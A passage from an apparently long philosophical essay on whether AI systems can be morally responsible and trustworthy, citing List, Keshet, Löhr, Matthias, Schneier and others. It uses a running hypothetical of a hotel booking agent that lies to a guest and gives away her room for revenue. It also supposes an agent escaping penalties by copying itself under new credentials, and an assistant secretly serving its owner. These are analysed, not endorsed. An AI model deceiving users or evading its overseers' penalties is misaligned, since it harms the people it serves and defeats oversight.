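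People could still penalize an AI agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests cutting off its access to communication networks, charging it for computing power, or giving it a bank account and deactivating the agent when the money runs out. But an agent might escape these penalties by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of a failing company can escape its debts by starting another. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that designers can easily make a system respond to incentives and just as easily make it stop. Penalties might therefore influence an agent only while someone ensures that it keeps the same identity and continues to respond to them.

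However, people can be to blame even when punishment is no longer possible. A swindler who confesses on his deathbed has betrayed his victims even if he dies before anyone can punish him. Véliz could answer that he was the kind of being that minds punishment. But if that is what matters, the argument from punishment depends on her claim that responsibility requires feeling, and adds little to it.

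Besides making someone suffer, blaming them can be a way to protest what they did, show that one takes a norm seriously, and start a conversation about right and wrong. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), by two of the philosophers who described Tesber, argues that blaming machines can serve many of the same purposes. *Robot Criminals* argues that convicting a robot of a crime could express censure and relieve some of the victims' distress.

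These may be good reasons for blaming machines, but they don't show that machines deserve it. Publicly blaming the booking agent might warn other travellers even if the agent bore no moral responsibility. Altehenger and colleagues recognise this, so they argue separately that machines can be blameworthy.

### The case for responsible machines

The best recent case for machine responsibility combines Semler's argument with the philosopher Christian List's work on free will. Free will often seems to be what a programmed system most obviously lacks. List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system has it if it meets three conditions:

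- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

According to List, a system meets these conditions if they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour. The booking agent could have kept Priya's room, and it might well have done so if it hadn't been trying to raise revenue. An explanation that mentions its goal and its options may be more useful than a list of its internal calculations. Those calculations don't rule out free will, any more than the workings of brain cells rule it out in people. List also doesn't require control over everything that formed one's character, just as a court that holds someone to a contract doesn't ask whether he chose his upbringing.

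List doesn't claim that present AI systems have free will, and free will alone wouldn't make them responsible. They would also need to possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong, as Semler describes. If Semler is right that none of this requires feeling, a machine could in principle have bad conduct attributed to it and be answerable for what it does. Semler accepts that theories of responsibility centred on emotion would still exclude such a machine.

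Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible. In his view, a responsible agent must be committed to its actions and see them as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the number means something only to people. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is and draw one at random according to those probabilities, which he says isn't a choice.

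Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but List doesn't rely on randomness. Keshet also says that models learn only to predict human text and don't sample their own outputs during training, but many agents now do learn from their own outputs during reinforcement learning. The Othello experiment suggests that a model can calculate probabilities while also representing the world.

Keshet's stronger point is that nothing in a language model answers for its outputs as its own. Suppose Priya complains the next morning. If the agent keeps no memory between conversations, it won't know that it lied to her. It might apologise if shown a record of what it wrote, but it might apologise just as readily for a fabricated one. If each conversation involves a different agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might, the one that lied no longer exists. A lasting memory would help, but the agent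 would also have to treat what it remembered as something it had done and might need to put right.

Irrelevant features of a prompt can also change what current models do, which is partly why Ward finds the evidence about their agency mixed. If the agent would have kept the room for a guest who wrote "please", its decision wasn't under the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza describe. So List and Semler give good reasons to think a machine *could* be responsible, but weaker reasons to think the hotel's agent is.

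### Companies

People trust and blame companies, even though companies have no feelings of their own. ChatGPT users who lost access to GPT-4o, for example, felt betrayed by OpenAI. If a company can betray people, it may seem unfair to say that a machine can't because it has no feelings.

According to Ryan, some philosophers think that people who trust a company trust the organisation itself, while others think they really trust all the people in it to keep to its standards. Hakli and Mäkelä's view of responsibility is similar to the second of these. They argue that a group acts only through its members, who keep control of what they do, so the members are ultimately responsible. They accept that this argument doesn't work for robots, which can act without continuous human control. On this point, a robot is a better candidate for responsibility than a company.

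But companies have conscious members, as Semler notes, even if they aren't conscious as groups, and those members can do things the company itself can't. If Priya writes to the hotel, a manager can read her letter, imagine being stranded at midnight, and change how the hotel uses its agent. Véliz could therefore accept that companies are responsible and still deny that machines are.

Suppose software agents gradually replace the hotel's staff, until nobody works there and the owners have stopped paying attention. The company would still have a bank account, and a court could order it to refund Priya. It is much less clear that she would have anyone to resent, except perhaps the owners for leaving the hotel to run itself. If she would have no one else to resent, then people blame companies partly because somebody in them can understand a complaint. Someone who thinks the empty hotel could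 betray Priya should find it easier to accept that a machine could.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, thinks that trusting a company is a different kind of trust from trusting a friend. Someone can ask a friend to deliver a package across town or pay the post office to do it. Trust in the friend depends on the friend's morals and reputation, while trust in the post office, which Schneier calls social trust, depends mainly on laws and technology that make the service predictable. He warns that people already mistake companies for friends, and will make the same mistake with AI because it talks like a person.

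The warning is good, but it doesn't follow that people merely rely on companies. Priya has a claim to the room the hotel promised her. So trust in a company may involve a commitment even if it lacks the goodwill people expect from a friend.

The comparison with companies therefore gives only a little support to the view that a machine can be morally responsible. It suggests that a trustee needn't have feelings of its own, but the companies people blame have members who can answer for them. A machine has no such members, though it usually has a company behind it.

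### Responsibility gaps

Sometimes the people behind a machine don't seem to be responsible either. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He described a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and adjusts itself to shorten waits. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the company loses money because she misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias therefore thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

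Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a different kind of responsibility gap. An obligation that arises from speech is owed to a particular person. If a neighbour promises to mow Priya's lawn and doesn't, she has a special right to complain. When a chatbot breaks a promise, the user looks for whoever owed it to her, but the chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anything. Some philosophers say the promise belongs to the company, which speaks through the chatbot. Löhr replies that users can't make sense of their conversations without treating the chatbot itself as committed. So either chatbots don't really speak, or people need a broader concept of responsibility that includes them. Löhr prefers the broader concept.

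Löhr's argument is weakest when a business uses a chatbot to deal with its customers, since the hotel can owe the room to Priya in particular. It works better for a personal assistant, such as the one he imagines that gets the time of a film wrong and promises to be more careful. The assistant's maker probably hasn't made that commitment on its behalf. But broadening the concept of responsibility wouldn't by itself make the assistant more careful or give the user anyone better to complain to. It may be more accurate to say that nobody made the user a promise.

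Ryan and Joanna Bryson reject the idea that a machine's independence excuses its maker from responsibility. Bryson argues that people who build a machine to do something and then hold the machine responsible for doing it are disowning their own design. Ryan compares AI to other products, which their makers have a duty to make safe. He sees it as an advantage if this duty makes companies more cautious about what they release.

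Matthias can accept part of this. He allows that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but that isn't the same as being responsible for the executive's wait. The reply by Bryson and Ryan closes the responsibility gap when a company has been careless, or when the law makes it pay regardless of fault. If the company tested the lift thoroughly and explained the risks, perhaps nobody is to blame. Some philosophers say that such cases are just accidents, and if they are right, there is no responsibility gap in these cases.

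Bryson and Ryan also worry that calling AI trustworthy or responsible helps companies avoid blame. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, says the same about treating AI as a moral agent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports some evidence for this from an experiment based on publicised AI failures. When the failure involved a moral violation, people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Other results are less consistent. In one experiment, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree. In one study of cars, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made mistakes, but in another they blamed automated drivers more.

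Blaming a machine needn't reduce what its maker owes. Blame and financial responsibility are different, and Air Canada had to pay even though it tried to treat its chatbot as a separate party. *Robot Criminals* argues that convicting a robot wouldn't absolve its manufacturer, trainer or owner.

### Trusting the people and institutions behind AI

If machines can't yet answer for what they do, we might place our trust elsewhere. Ryan looks to the companies, while Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani think that trust can extend to a whole network that includes the technology. They start from Walker's idea of default trust, in which people in a city or a hospital expect others to follow the practices of the place, usually without thinking about it and often without knowing who those others are. They argue that eBay users, for example, can trust the network of support staff, financial advisers, developers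 and software that an auction depends on.

In another of Walker's examples, an airline passenger who gets bad service may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Similarly, Priya can resent the hotel without knowing who set up the booking agent. But Ryan replies that being part of a network that people trust doesn't make something trusted. eBay's users trust the company to protect them from fraud, but only rely on its website to work. A network can also make it harder to tell who is to blame. If a sale goes wrong, the buyer needs to know who should put it right, and learning that responsibility is spread across the network doesn't help her much.

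Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), develop a model based on trust in institutions. They want to avoid restricting trustworthiness to full moral agents or reducing it to reliability. They treat an AI system as a complex system within a larger institution, and limit their account to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both.

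To see what the second condition adds, suppose a bank's lending system predicts very accurately who will repay, but it turns down a woman who missed two payments while she was in hospital and cannot take her hospital stay into account. If the reason for the missed payments matters morally, the system is reliable but not trustworthy. The second condition improves on Simion and Kelp's account, on which a recommender can be trustworthy just by keeping people watching. On this model, a loan officer could supply the missing response by reading the woman's explanation and overruling the software.

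However, trustworthiness then belongs to the combination of the software and the bank's staff and procedures, so Ryan could accept the model without agreeing that people can trust the machine. Purves and colleagues also don't intend the model to cover an agent that books rooms, since booking a room doesn't involve deciding whether someone qualifies for anything.

Schneier's proposals would cover such agents. He argues that trustworthy AI requires trustworthy companies, and that governments have to make companies trustworthy because the market won't. He recommends laws that require openness about how companies train and use AI, safety rules, and penalties large enough to change behaviour. He also wants some companies to have fiduciary duties, like those that require doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests. He worries that a personal assistant will seem to work for its user while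 secretly serving its owner. Suppose Priya's own assistant had recommended the hotel because the hotel paid its maker a commission. If the maker had a fiduciary duty to her, she could hold it responsible for disloyalty, even if the assistant itself could owe her nothing.
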